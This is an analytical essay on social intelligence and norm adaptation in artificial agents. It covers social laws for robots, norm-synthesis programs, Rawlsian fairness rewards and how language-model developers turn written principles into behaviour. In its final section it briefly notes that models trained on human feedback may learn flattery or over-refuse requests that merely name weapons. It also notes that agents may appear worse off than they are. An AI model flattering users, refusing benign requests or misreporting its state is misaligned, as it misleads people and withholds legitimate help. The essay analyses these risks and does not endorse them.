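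On another account, social intelligence consists in balancing private and social benefit. Hogg and Jennings called their rule for weighting the two "socially intelligent reasoning". This account excludes the manipulator, who puts no weight on others, and includes the reformer. But the rule describes social responsibility better than social intelligence, because a weight reflects what an agent cares about, not what it is able to do. If two agents predict everyone's gains and losses equally well, but one has a social weight of one half and the other a weight of zero, the selfish agent is worse to deal with but no less intelligent. An agent with an ideal weight may also misjudge people so badly that its help is unwelcome.

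One could also judge agents only by their results, ignoring what goes on inside them. On this account, socially intelligent agents each learn for their own benefit and still reach efficient cooperation, where no agent could do better without another doing worse. In the shared network link example, mutual grabbing is inefficient because it gives each program 1, while mutual restraint would give each 3. If only one program grabs, the outcome is efficient, but the other program gets nothing when it could have secured at least 1 by grabbing too. Of the four outcomes in the payoff table, only mutual restraint is efficient and gives each program at least what it could secure alone.

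This is attractive to designers because they can measure it. It also raises a problem for the weak reading. Two programs that meet every day could cooperate efficiently without any norm, because each may restrain itself only to avoid retaliation. The threat of retaliation doesn't work among strangers who meet once, so norms matter more there. But the result depends on the partner as much as on the agent. Suppose A restrains itself as long as its partner does. It earns 3 in each round with a similar partner but soon earns only 1 with a partner that always grabs, although its ability is the same in both pairs. A similar gap exists in research on people. *Socially-Minded Intelligence* (2024) argues that work on collective intelligence explains how a group can be more or less intelligent but not how acting together affects the intelligence of its members, judged by their own goals.

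Norling (2016), in *Don't Lose Sight of the Forest*, gives the broadest account, treating social intelligence as a set of linked abilities. She argues that agent researchers have used the term for years while studying only parts of it, and cites Boman and Verhagen's paper as an example limited to norms. She divides the psychologist Philip Vernon's 1933 definition into five components: getting along with people in general, ease in society, knowledge of social matters, responsiveness to other members of a group, and insight into the moods and personalities of strangers. She relates the third and fourth to norms, so by this count norm adaptation involves two of the five components of social intelligence.

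Norling's model of an agent has three parts: the agent's self-image and relationships, its norms, and its models of other minds. These parts influence one another and the agent's reasoning. She tests the model on trust. A buyer's trust in a seller rises each time the goods arrive after payment and falls when they don't. To represent this, the model needs a record of how far the agent trusts each partner, which belongs with its relationships, and a way to recognise what the partner has done.

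The example shows that the model can accommodate trust. It is weaker evidence that the model's parts depend on one another, since Norling herself finds that this kind of trust fits almost entirely within one part. Research on learning norms by observation better supports her claim. An observer who sees a person walk past free food can infer a norm only if it has some idea of whether the person is hungry, so learning the norm depends on modelling the person's mind.

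*Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (2024) gives another list of abilities, taking five from a model that psychologists have tested on people (social perception, knowledge, memory, reasoning and creativity) and adding social interaction. The public seems to understand social intelligence in similar terms. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), participants associated social intelligence in AI agents with a broad set of abilities, although some denied that any AI agent could have it. These responses are evidence of what people mean by the term, and that usage conflicts with the thesis that adapting to norms amounts to social intelligence.

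An account of social intelligence as a bundle of abilities can fit almost any case, because its supporters can add an ability whenever they meet a counterexample. To be informative, the account has to predict which abilities fail together. For instance, removing an agent's models of other minds should make it worse at learning norms. If it didn't, modeling minds and learning norms would be less closely linked than Norling believes. Even a complete bundle of abilities would not exclude the manipulator, whose fault is a lack of concern for others.

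### Whether the ability is itself learned

Psychologists disagree about where the human capacity for norms comes from. They agree that people learn particular norms, such as whom they may marry or when to wear a hat, but nativists hold that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for learning and applying norms. Heyes, who opposes this view, considers the 2006 model by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich its clearest statement. In their model, one mechanism detects signs of a norm and infers its content. Another stores the rule and motivates the person to comply and to punish those who don't.

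Nativists cite the facts that every human society has norms, that norms matter greatly to survival and reproduction, that children grasp them early, and that people comply and punish even when they gain nothing by it. Heyes accepts most of these facts but denies that they show people inherit a specialised mechanism for norms. Societies with similar problems and the same general learning abilities could have developed norms independently. Nor does the importance of norms imply an evolved mechanism, since reading is also important but is too recent for people to have evolved one for it. Three-year-olds do protest when a puppet does something the wrong way, but this would be evidence of an inborn mechanism only if they had not yet had the chance to learn such behaviour. Parents often teach it without meaning to, through casual remarks and emotional reactions to what other people do.

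The evidence about punishment has also weakened. In laboratory games, where the experimenter is always watching, people pay to punish a player who has cheated someone else. Heyes cites studies in more natural settings that find such punishment is rare when nobody is watching.

A mechanism built to detect norms should distinguish what is common from what is required, but people confuse the two throughout their lives. Researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained this in terms of what was allowed. Adults who learned about an imaginary hunting tool formed an idea of its "normal" length that blended the lengths they had seen most often with the lengths that worked best. Artificial norm learners that mistake a shared habit for a rule therefore make an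 error that people also make.

In Heyes's account, young children comply with norms through general processes of learning and reward that many animals share. They also enforce norms unintentionally, because unfamiliar behaviour makes them uncomfortable and therefore less friendly. Explicit thought about what people ought to do comes later. Heyes calls it a "cognitive gadget", a specialised mental process that children build from reasoning and mentalising (thinking about what others believe and want) through contact with other people.

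These findings show that general learning plays a large part, but they can't exclude an imperfect specialised mechanism that works alongside it. Heyes presents her account as a framework for testing the two views against each other and says she isn't trying to prove it right. Her proposed tests would compare what children can do at each age with what they have had the chance to learn.

Neither outcome would support the strong reading of Boman and Verhagen's thesis, though both are compatible with the weak reading. If people build their explicit grasp of norms from an ability to think about minds, then mature norm adaptation depends on another social ability and can't be the whole of social intelligence. If the nativists are right, norm learning is a separate faculty, which a person could in principle have while understanding others poorly, like the copying newcomer.

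### What a language model's score can show

Researchers who test language-model agents must choose among these accounts, at least implicitly. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviews tests of whether such agents behave like people. Some measure whether an agent can reason about what others are concealing, which fits the account based on modelling minds. Others use games to check whether agents trust one another as people do, or check whether norms arise in a simulated town and become part of the agents' plans. The benchmark SOTOPIA-EVAL treats social intelligence as a combination of several things. It places agents in various social scenarios and scores them on believability, knowledge, handling of secrets, relationships, social rules, and financial and material benefits.

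Only one of these six dimensions covers norms, so an average score is a weak measure of norm adaptation. If each dimension were worth 10 points, an agent with 10 for social rules and 4 for relationships would have the same average as one with those two scores reversed and the rest equal. The first might resemble the copying newcomer. A skilled manipulator could score well on believability, secrets and material benefits, and would lose points for social rules only if the evaluator noticed the manipulation.

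A high score for social rules also doesn't show that an agent adapts. If the customs are familiar, a model may know them from its training text, even when the conversation is new. This knowledge is useful, but the thesis is about adaptation, and its second premise is that norms change.

Testers could distinguish adaptation from stored knowledge by changing a group's norms partway through. Suppose an agent has 100 encounters with a group that follows a familiar custom for the first 50 and an invented one for the rest. An agent that relies only on stored knowledge gets 50 right, while one that needs 5 mistakes to notice the change gets 95. Both would get 100 if the custom never changed. If testers average these results with those from nine groups whose familiar customs stay the same, the agents score 95% and 99.5%, and the gap between them shrinks from 45 percentage points to 4.5. Testers therefore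 need to report results for changing groups separately.

The test should also include false alarms, such as one visitor telling the agent that the custom has changed while everyone else carries on as before. An agent that switches at once adapts fastest but is easy to manipulate. To score well, an agent would have to follow the group rather than the visitor.

Edmonds (2008), in *The social embedding of intelligence*, argues that social interaction is a better test of intelligence. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and Edmonds argues that a machine could pass it over an extended period only if it were embedded in society. Over months, a group's customs might change without anyone announcing it, and other members would remember how the agent had treated them. Testers could then see whether the people who dealt with it early on still wanted to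 deal with it later. A newcomer that copied others, or a manipulator, would find this harder to pass than a short test.

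## Whether norms can be learned or must be designed in

Before an agent joins a group, its designer has to decide which norms to build into it and which to let it learn from the people and agents around it.

### The case for writing norms in

Some norms have to hold from an agent's first action, which is a reason to design them in. This reason applies only to norms whose violation does serious or permanent harm, such as the norm that a care robot must not give a lethal dose. A robot that leaves its lorry for too long can learn to do better the next day.

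An agent that learns by trial has to break a norm before it can receive the penalty. If it keeps exploring, it will keep breaking the norm even after learning it. Suppose an agent chooses at random among five actions in a tenth of its decisions, and one of the five is forbidden. Exploration alone will lead it to take the forbidden action about 20 times in every 1,000 decisions. This is a problem for learning by trial in the real setting, but much less of one for agents that learn by watching others, taking advice or making their mistakes in a simulation that is close enough to the real setting.

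People can also check a norm in advance only if someone has stated it. An inspector who finds "give way to the left" and "give way to the right" in the same rulebook can see that two robots at a corner may wait for each other forever. Nobody could find that conflict by reading the numbers inside a trained neural network, though some learning systems store what they learn as readable if-then rules. However, the inspector can't learn from the rulebook whether the robots obey it.

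These reasons support writing in a few norms against serious harm. They give much less support to writing in all the others.

### Traffic laws for robots

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) works out how designers could set rules for a whole population of robots. One of its examples is a Stanford project that aimed to put about 100 mobile robots in a building, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer would control all the robots, and robots that had to negotiate at every encounter would get little else done. A social law, which forbids certain actions in certain states, reduces the need for both central control and negotiation. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two robots meet head-on, so they don't need to negotiate or have a traffic controller direct them.

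They studied this idea on an idealised floor, a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns. If the robots can't sense one another, a designer can make them all follow the same winding circuit through every square. The robots never collide, because they all keep moving at the same speed. But on a 100 by 100 grid, the circuit has 10,000 squares, so a robot that needs the square it has just left must make 9,999 more moves.

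Robots that can sense others one square away can do much better. Shoham and Tennenholtz lay a network of one-way streets over the grid. Robots move right on odd rows of the network and left on even rows, down on odd columns and up on even columns. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. A robot may turn only a few times before entering the block that contains its destination, where stricter rules govern how it moves, waits and leaves.

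Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that robots obeying this law never collide. A trip that would take a lone robot time *t* takes at most about *t* + 2*n*, so a trip of *n* squares takes up to about three times as long as on an empty floor. Long trips use hardly any extra energy, because a waiting robot can switch off its engine. These results are for large grids with few robots, roughly 100 robots on a grid with 10,000 rows. The robots also keep some freedom. For instance, a robot with several errands can choose their order, and the designer doesn't need to know its reasons.

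### How hard it is to find a good law

Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote these traffic laws by hand, but they also asked whether a computer could find a law from a description of the agents. The designer first marks some states as important, such as being at a particular loading bay. A law is useful if an agent that obeys it can get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents legally do. Agents can block one another if the law forbids too little, and an agent may have no legal way to reach its goal if it forbids too much.

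Finding a useful law has been proved to be NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The search is hard because a prohibition can make one plan reliable and another impossible, so the designer can't consider prohibitions one at a time. With 20 actions that a law could allow or forbid, there are about a million combinations, and with 40 there are about a trillion.

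This result concerns the hardest cases, so designers can still find good laws for particular places even if no program can find them quickly for every place. Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that a society whose circumstances don't change has to compute its law only once, so a slow search may be acceptable. The search also becomes manageable if an agent consists of a few simple parts, such as its position and its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. And a person can see that keeping right is useful without simulating anyone's route.

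Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, consider minimality and simplicity as grounds for choosing among several laws that may be useful in the same place. These criteria can conflict, as when a simple rule that nobody may enter an aisle while a forklift is there also keeps out robots that could have passed safely.

### Laws that nobody gains by breaking

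The traffic laws work only if every programmer obeys them. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, dropped this assumption and looked for laws that agents would have no reason to break. He defines a law for two agents as stable if neither can raise its guaranteed payoff by taking a forbidden action while the other obeys. Every action the law allows an agent must also guarantee it the same payoff, since the agent would otherwise ignore the worse ones.

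On the shared network link, a law that requires both programs to restrain themselves gives each a payoff of 3. It isn't stable, because a program that breaks it while the other obeys gets 5. The only stable law requires both programs to grab bandwidth, and it guarantees each a payoff of only 1. To make restraint stable, the designer has to change the payoffs, for example with a large enough fine for breaking the law.

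A law can be stable even when no convention is, because a convention limits each agent to one action, while a law can allow several. Suppose two programs each invest in A, B, C or D. The table shows invented payoffs for one program when the other chooses A or B, and the same payoffs apply with the roles reversed. If either program chooses C or D, at least one program gets a payoff below 1.

| Own choice | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Worst case |
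|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **D** | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the designer tells both programs to choose A, either can get 3 by switching to D while the other chooses A. If the designer only forbids C and D, a program that switches to D gets 3 if the other has chosen A, but 0 if it has chosen B. Switching therefore lowers the program's guaranteed payoff from 1 to 0, which is not a gain under Tennenholtz's definition. Forbidding only C and D is stable because neither program can predict whether the other will choose A or B.

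However, this stability depends on agents considering only the worst case. A program that considered A and B equally likely would expect 1.5 from D and break the law. Tennenholtz defends worst-case reasoning for agents that have to guarantee results, such as a contractor that has promised to complete a fixed number of tasks for a client. Such reasoning is less plausible for a program free to take risks with its owner's money.

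Tennenholtz also proves that some situations have no stable law. For example, when a robot chooses whether to leave its lorry and an enforcer chooses whether to check on it, one of them can always gain by changing its choice. Even where a stable law exists, finding it is NP-complete in general.

### Why designers can't list every norm

The case for learning is that norms are too numerous, too local and too changeable for anyone to write them all down. Possible rules multiply quickly even at a simple road junction. *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems* (Morales, 2015) describes a car that sees three squares of road, to its left, in front and to its right. Each square can be in one of six states, such as empty or occupied by a car heading left. This gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 situations in which a rule might forbid the car to go, and more than 10⁶⁵ possible sets of such rules. With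 six squares, there would be 46,656 situations.

A designer doesn't have to consider all of these separately, since a general rule such as giving way to the right covers many at once. But general rules need exceptions that suit the place. For example, how long a robot may leave its lorry unattended depends on how common theft is, and the company that built the robot may never have seen the warehouse.

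In *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, Chopra and Singh (2018) point out how much norms about slavery, women's rights and gay rights have changed over two centuries. Few people today would want agents built in 1800 with the norms of that time fixed in them.

Morales adds that designers often don't know which agents will take part. In an open system, agents with different owners come and go, and nobody can predict how all of them will behave, so a designer who has to identify every undesirable situation beforehand will miss some. This is a good argument for learning the details of many norms, but it doesn't apply to norms that are few, general and lasting, such as a ban on lethal doses.

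### Three objections to learning

An agent that learns a group's behaviour perfectly may still not have learned how it ought to behave, because what a group does isn't necessarily right. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, warn that agents that learn from existing behaviour may perpetuate unethical norms.

Watching for scoldings as well as habits partly answers this objection, because an agent can then learn what the group demands. But it won't learn from the scoldings whether a norm is good. If a warehouse crew scolds anyone who helps the temporary workers, an agent new to the crew can learn that norm too, and seeing more scoldings will only make it surer that the crew has the norm.

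Defenders of learning can reply that designers face the same gap, since a rule isn't right just because a designer wrote it. Designers also learned most of their moral views from other people. But a written rule is definite enough for others to dispute, and they can ask the designer for reasons. An agent that has copied the crew can give no reason except that the crew behaves this way.

Another objection is that the same conduct can fit several norms. Suppose a newcomer sees robots stop for 20 people in an aisle, all of them wearing yellow safety vests. The norm could be to stop for people or to stop for anyone in a vest. Both norms predict all 20 stops equally well, so by Bayes' theorem the odds between them don't change, and a thousand more such stops wouldn't change them. From these stops alone, the newcomer can't tell whether to stop for a visitor without a vest.

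The newcomer could sensibly ask someone, or stop to be safe, since a needless stop takes a few seconds and a collision could kill the visitor. But this relies on knowing how bad a collision is, which the newcomer couldn't have learned from the 20 stops. Written rules can be ambiguous too, since "Stop for staff" doesn't settle whether to stop for a visiting engineer. But someone writing a rule can mention visitors even if none has ever come, whereas an observer has to wait for one to learn how to treat them.

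The third objection is that groups can settle on norms that exploit some of their members. Suppose old and new robots often meet in an aisle that is too narrow for them to pass. A robot that reverses loses 3 units, but if neither reverses, each loses 10. The group adopts the norm that the old robot always reverses. An old robot that refused would lose 10 instead of 3, so it complies, and the new robots have no reason to change the norm.

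If the robots took turns, each would lose an average of 1.5 per meeting. The total loss would still be 3, so an agent that maximises the sum of utilities has no reason to prefer taking turns. Woodgate and her colleagues similarly criticise earlier research on norm emergence, because a group that only maximises its total welfare may treat a minority unfairly.

Designed norms can be exploitative too. A designer could impose the same rule on the old robots, and it would be a stable law by Tennenholtz's definition. The company that makes the new robots might do so on purpose. Groups of learning agents can also develop pointless rules, or a bias that no single agent showed at first, but an exploitative norm is worse because some members benefit from keeping it. Whoever sets or learns the norms needs a standard of fairness that doesn't come from the group's current practice.

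### Rules written after collisions

Morales divides the work of creating norms between a designer and a separate program that learns, the Norm Synthesis Machine. The program monitors the agents and creates a rule when something goes wrong, so the agents don't have to agree on norms or invent them.

In the traffic simulation, the program adds a rule when cars collide in a situation that no existing rule covers. It compares the collision with similar earlier ones to decide which car to hold responsible, then works out what that car could detect just before the collision. The new rule forbids cars to go when they detect the same thing. For example, if the responsible car had an empty road to its left and in front but another car approaching from its right, cars in that position must now wait.

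The program also scores its rules. A rule scores well when cars that obey it avoid collisions and cars that break it collide, and badly when cars obey it and still collide or break it and get through safely. If the score over the last 100 results drops below 0.2, the program withdraws the rule. Occasional violations are useful because they show whether a rule is still needed.

In a typical run, cars broke the rules that applied to them 10% of the time. The first collision came at step 12, and the program wrote its last rule at step 309, which brought the total to 16. Over the next 5,000 steps, the rules didn't change and cars that followed them caused no collisions. In 100 runs, the program produced only seven different sets of rules, and two of them accounted for 81 runs.

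The 16 rules restricted cars more than necessary. Some required a car to give way to the left and others to the right, although one side would have been enough. The program scores each rule separately, so it can't detect when one rule makes another redundant. Morales notes that it would even keep a rule requiring cars to stay still forever, because such a rule would prevent collisions so well.

The program also performed poorly when cars often disobeyed its rules. When cars broke 10% of the rules that applied to them, every run settled on a lasting set of rules. At 20%, fewer runs did, and above 30%, none did. Sometimes a good rule's score fell below the threshold by chance, so the program withdrew the rule and had to write it again after another collision. Morales developed later versions to produce fewer and more general rules, leave agents more freedom and gather more evidence before adopting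 a rule.

The designer still has to specify that a collision is undesirable, choose the terms in which the program can write rules, and set the threshold. If nobody has defined blocking an ambulance as a conflict, the program will never write a rule against it. The program also needs at least one collision before it can write its first rule, and a collision is harmless in a simulation but not on a real road.

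Morales also applied the method to an online community, where the program writes rules in response to users' complaints about inappropriate content. This is a better use for it, since a bad post usually does less harm than a crash. But if most users complain about the harmless posts of an unpopular minority, the program may write a rule against those posts. Learning from conflicts doesn't prevent exploitative norms if the majority decides what counts as a conflict.

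### A fairness principle inside the learner

Woodgate and her colleagues address exploitation by giving each agent a principle of fairness from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a society whose inequalities don't benefit everyone should give priority to those who have least. The corresponding rule, maximin, is to make the position of the worst-off member as good as possible. Under maximin, the robots in the narrow aisle should take turns, because the worst-off robot then loses 1.5 per meeting instead of 3.

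Woodgate and colleagues' agents, called RAWL·E, learn by reinforcement. Each agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after it acts. It adds 0.4 to its own reward if it raised that level, and subtracts 0.4 if it could have raised it but did something else. The researchers compare these adjustments to the happiness people feel when they help others and the guilt they feel when they don't. Because the agent sanctions itself, nobody else has to spend resources punishing it.

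The experiments used groups of four agents that gather berries on a grid and can eat them or throw them to one another. In one scenario, tall agents can see only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the other, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. The comparison agents were ordinary learners that also received a reward for throwing berries.

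The rewards explain much of what happened. An ordinary learner gets 1 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing it. A RAWL·E agent gets 0.8 for eating, because the researchers didn't want it to earn more reward overall. If throwing the berry would help the worst-off agent, eating it incurs the penalty of 0.4, which leaves 0.4. Throwing it earns 0.5 plus another 0.4, for a total of 0.9.

RAWL·E agents shared more. One of their norms was to throw a berry when a neighbour was doing badly and they themselves had high health and a medium number of berries. A behaviour counted as a norm once 90% of the agents had adopted it, which in a group of four means all of them. The table shows average results in the allotments over 2,000 runs. Well-being estimates how many days an agent has left to live, and the Gini index measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1.

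| | Ordinary learners | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The last three rows are less impressive, since neither difference in berries eaten was statistically significant and the effect on survival was negligible. The rise in total well-being is more interesting because maximin doesn't aim to raise the total. In other situations it could make the total much lower, since it ranks a group in which everyone has 2 above a group in which one member has 1 and the rest have 100.

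The published settings also don't fit the results. An agent that starts with 5 units of health and loses 0.01 per step would survive for 500 steps without eating, yet some groups died out in fewer than 50. This may only be a misprint, and it affects both groups, but it makes the size of the effects hard to interpret.

None of the RAWL·E groups started with an exploitative norm, so the experiment shows that a designed reward can influence which norms form, but not that it can overturn a bad norm once other agents follow it. The agents also saw one another's well-being accurately, whereas agents with competing owners would have a reason to appear worse off than they were.

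Woodgate and colleagues argue that maximin avoids deriving an "ought" from an "is" because philosophers justify it by reasoning, not by observing what people do. But philosophers disagree about maximin. In *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate (2025) accepts that every moral principle has some counter-intuitive implications, and that an AI system built on one moral doctrine may impose it on people who reject it. Woodgate and Ajmeri have since combined several principles in each agent, and report fairer and more sustainable results in a berry-gathering world than with any single principle. Someone still has to choose the principles and decide how to combine them.

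### Norms that belong to the whole system

Chopra and Singh think that choice shouldn't rest with the designer of a single agent. In their view, norms belong to a sociotechnical system, made up of people, organisations and the machines they use. The stakeholders (everyone with an interest in the system) should agree on its norms and revise them in light of what happens.

They illustrate this with driverless cars. The stakeholders include owners, passengers, manufacturers, insurers, regulators and the public, and they want safety, privacy and speed, among other things. One norm might forbid owners to use a car that has no certificate of roadworthiness. Another might require manufacturers to install a device that disables a car if someone drives it for more than an hour without a certificate. The owner could override the device by declaring an emergency. This arrangement combines an obligation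 that people can break, a physical constraint and an exception, none of which requires the car to work out the right norm for itself.

Chopra and Singh distinguish descriptive norms, which are what agents normally do, from prescriptive norms, which are what they ought to do. On this view, learning is a way to discover descriptive norms, and a habit becomes binding only if the stakeholders adopt it. This is a practical answer to the objection that common behaviour isn't necessarily right, because people must consider a habit before agents treat it as an obligation.

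Their example of a lender shows why it helps to look beyond the agent. The lender's program obeys the rules against discrimination and never uses an applicant's race, but it still rejects creditworthy black applicants. A regulator demands an explanation and finds that the lender broke no rule and couldn't have foreseen the result. The regulator can then change the rules to close the loophole and require lenders to report on their decisions every quarter. An agent that had learned the old rules perfectly would have made the same decisions, so better learning wouldn't have solved the problem.

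The weakness of this approach is that it depends on whose values count. Chopra and Singh call a system ethical, relative to a set of values, when its outcomes agree with those values. If a warehouse's values put the convenience of new robots above everything else, its rule for the narrow aisle would be ethical by those values. They accept that two systems can each be ethical by their own values and unethical by the other's. Chopra and Singh tell designers to ask whether they have identified all the stakeholders, and the owners of the old robots would presumably object to the rule if anyone consulted them. But consultation protects these owners only if they have some say in the decision, and Chopra and Singh leave many of the mechanisms for such decisions, including tools for debating and voting on norms, to future research.

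### Written rules and language models

Language model developers also combine design and learning. Anthropic describes how its models should behave in a constitution, and OpenAI does so in its Model Spec. People write and revise these documents, but training has to turn the text into behaviour, because the model doesn't run it as code.

In Constitutional AI, the model drafts an answer, criticises it using a written principle and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgements provide the reward for further training. The developers design the principles and the procedure, while the model learns to apply the principles to particular requests.

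When developers train a model on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developers use these predictions as the reward for training the first model. The developers choose the people and write their instructions, but the models learn much of the content of the norms from the people's choices.

The objections to learning from a group apply to these choices too. People may prefer flattering answers to accurate ones. If every dangerous request in the training data names a weapon, the model may learn to refuse requests that name weapons rather than requests with a harmful purpose. And if 90 of 100 raters enjoy jokes about the other 10, the model may learn to tell such jokes. A written principle can mention flattery, harmful purposes and respect for minorities, but the model still has to learn what these words mean in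 practice.

In their 2024 theory of appropriateness, Leibo and colleagues emphasise context. People behave differently with friends, with family and at work, and conduct that suits a comedy-writing assistant may not suit a customer-service agent. This supports the view that norms are too local to list. A developer could still design the limits that apply everywhere and tell the model its role, and the model could learn the finer details of each role from people familiar with that role.

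A model trained with a constitution may behave well because of its training examples rather than the written rules, so its good behaviour doesn't show that the rules carry over to new situations. Developers could test whether they do by training two copies of a model on the same examples, giving the written rules to only one, and comparing the copies on cases unlike any in training. If the copy without the rules handled 70 of 100 new cases correctly and the copy with them handled 85, the rules would probably explain the difference.

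The experiments with simpler agents can't fill this gap. Morales chose terms for the traffic rules to suit the junction where the cars drove, and Woodgate and colleagues chose rewards to suit berry gathering. They leave more complex and realistic settings to later work. Even a rule that carries over to unfamiliar cases may fail when it conflicts with the model's task, so developers need to test such conflicts separately.
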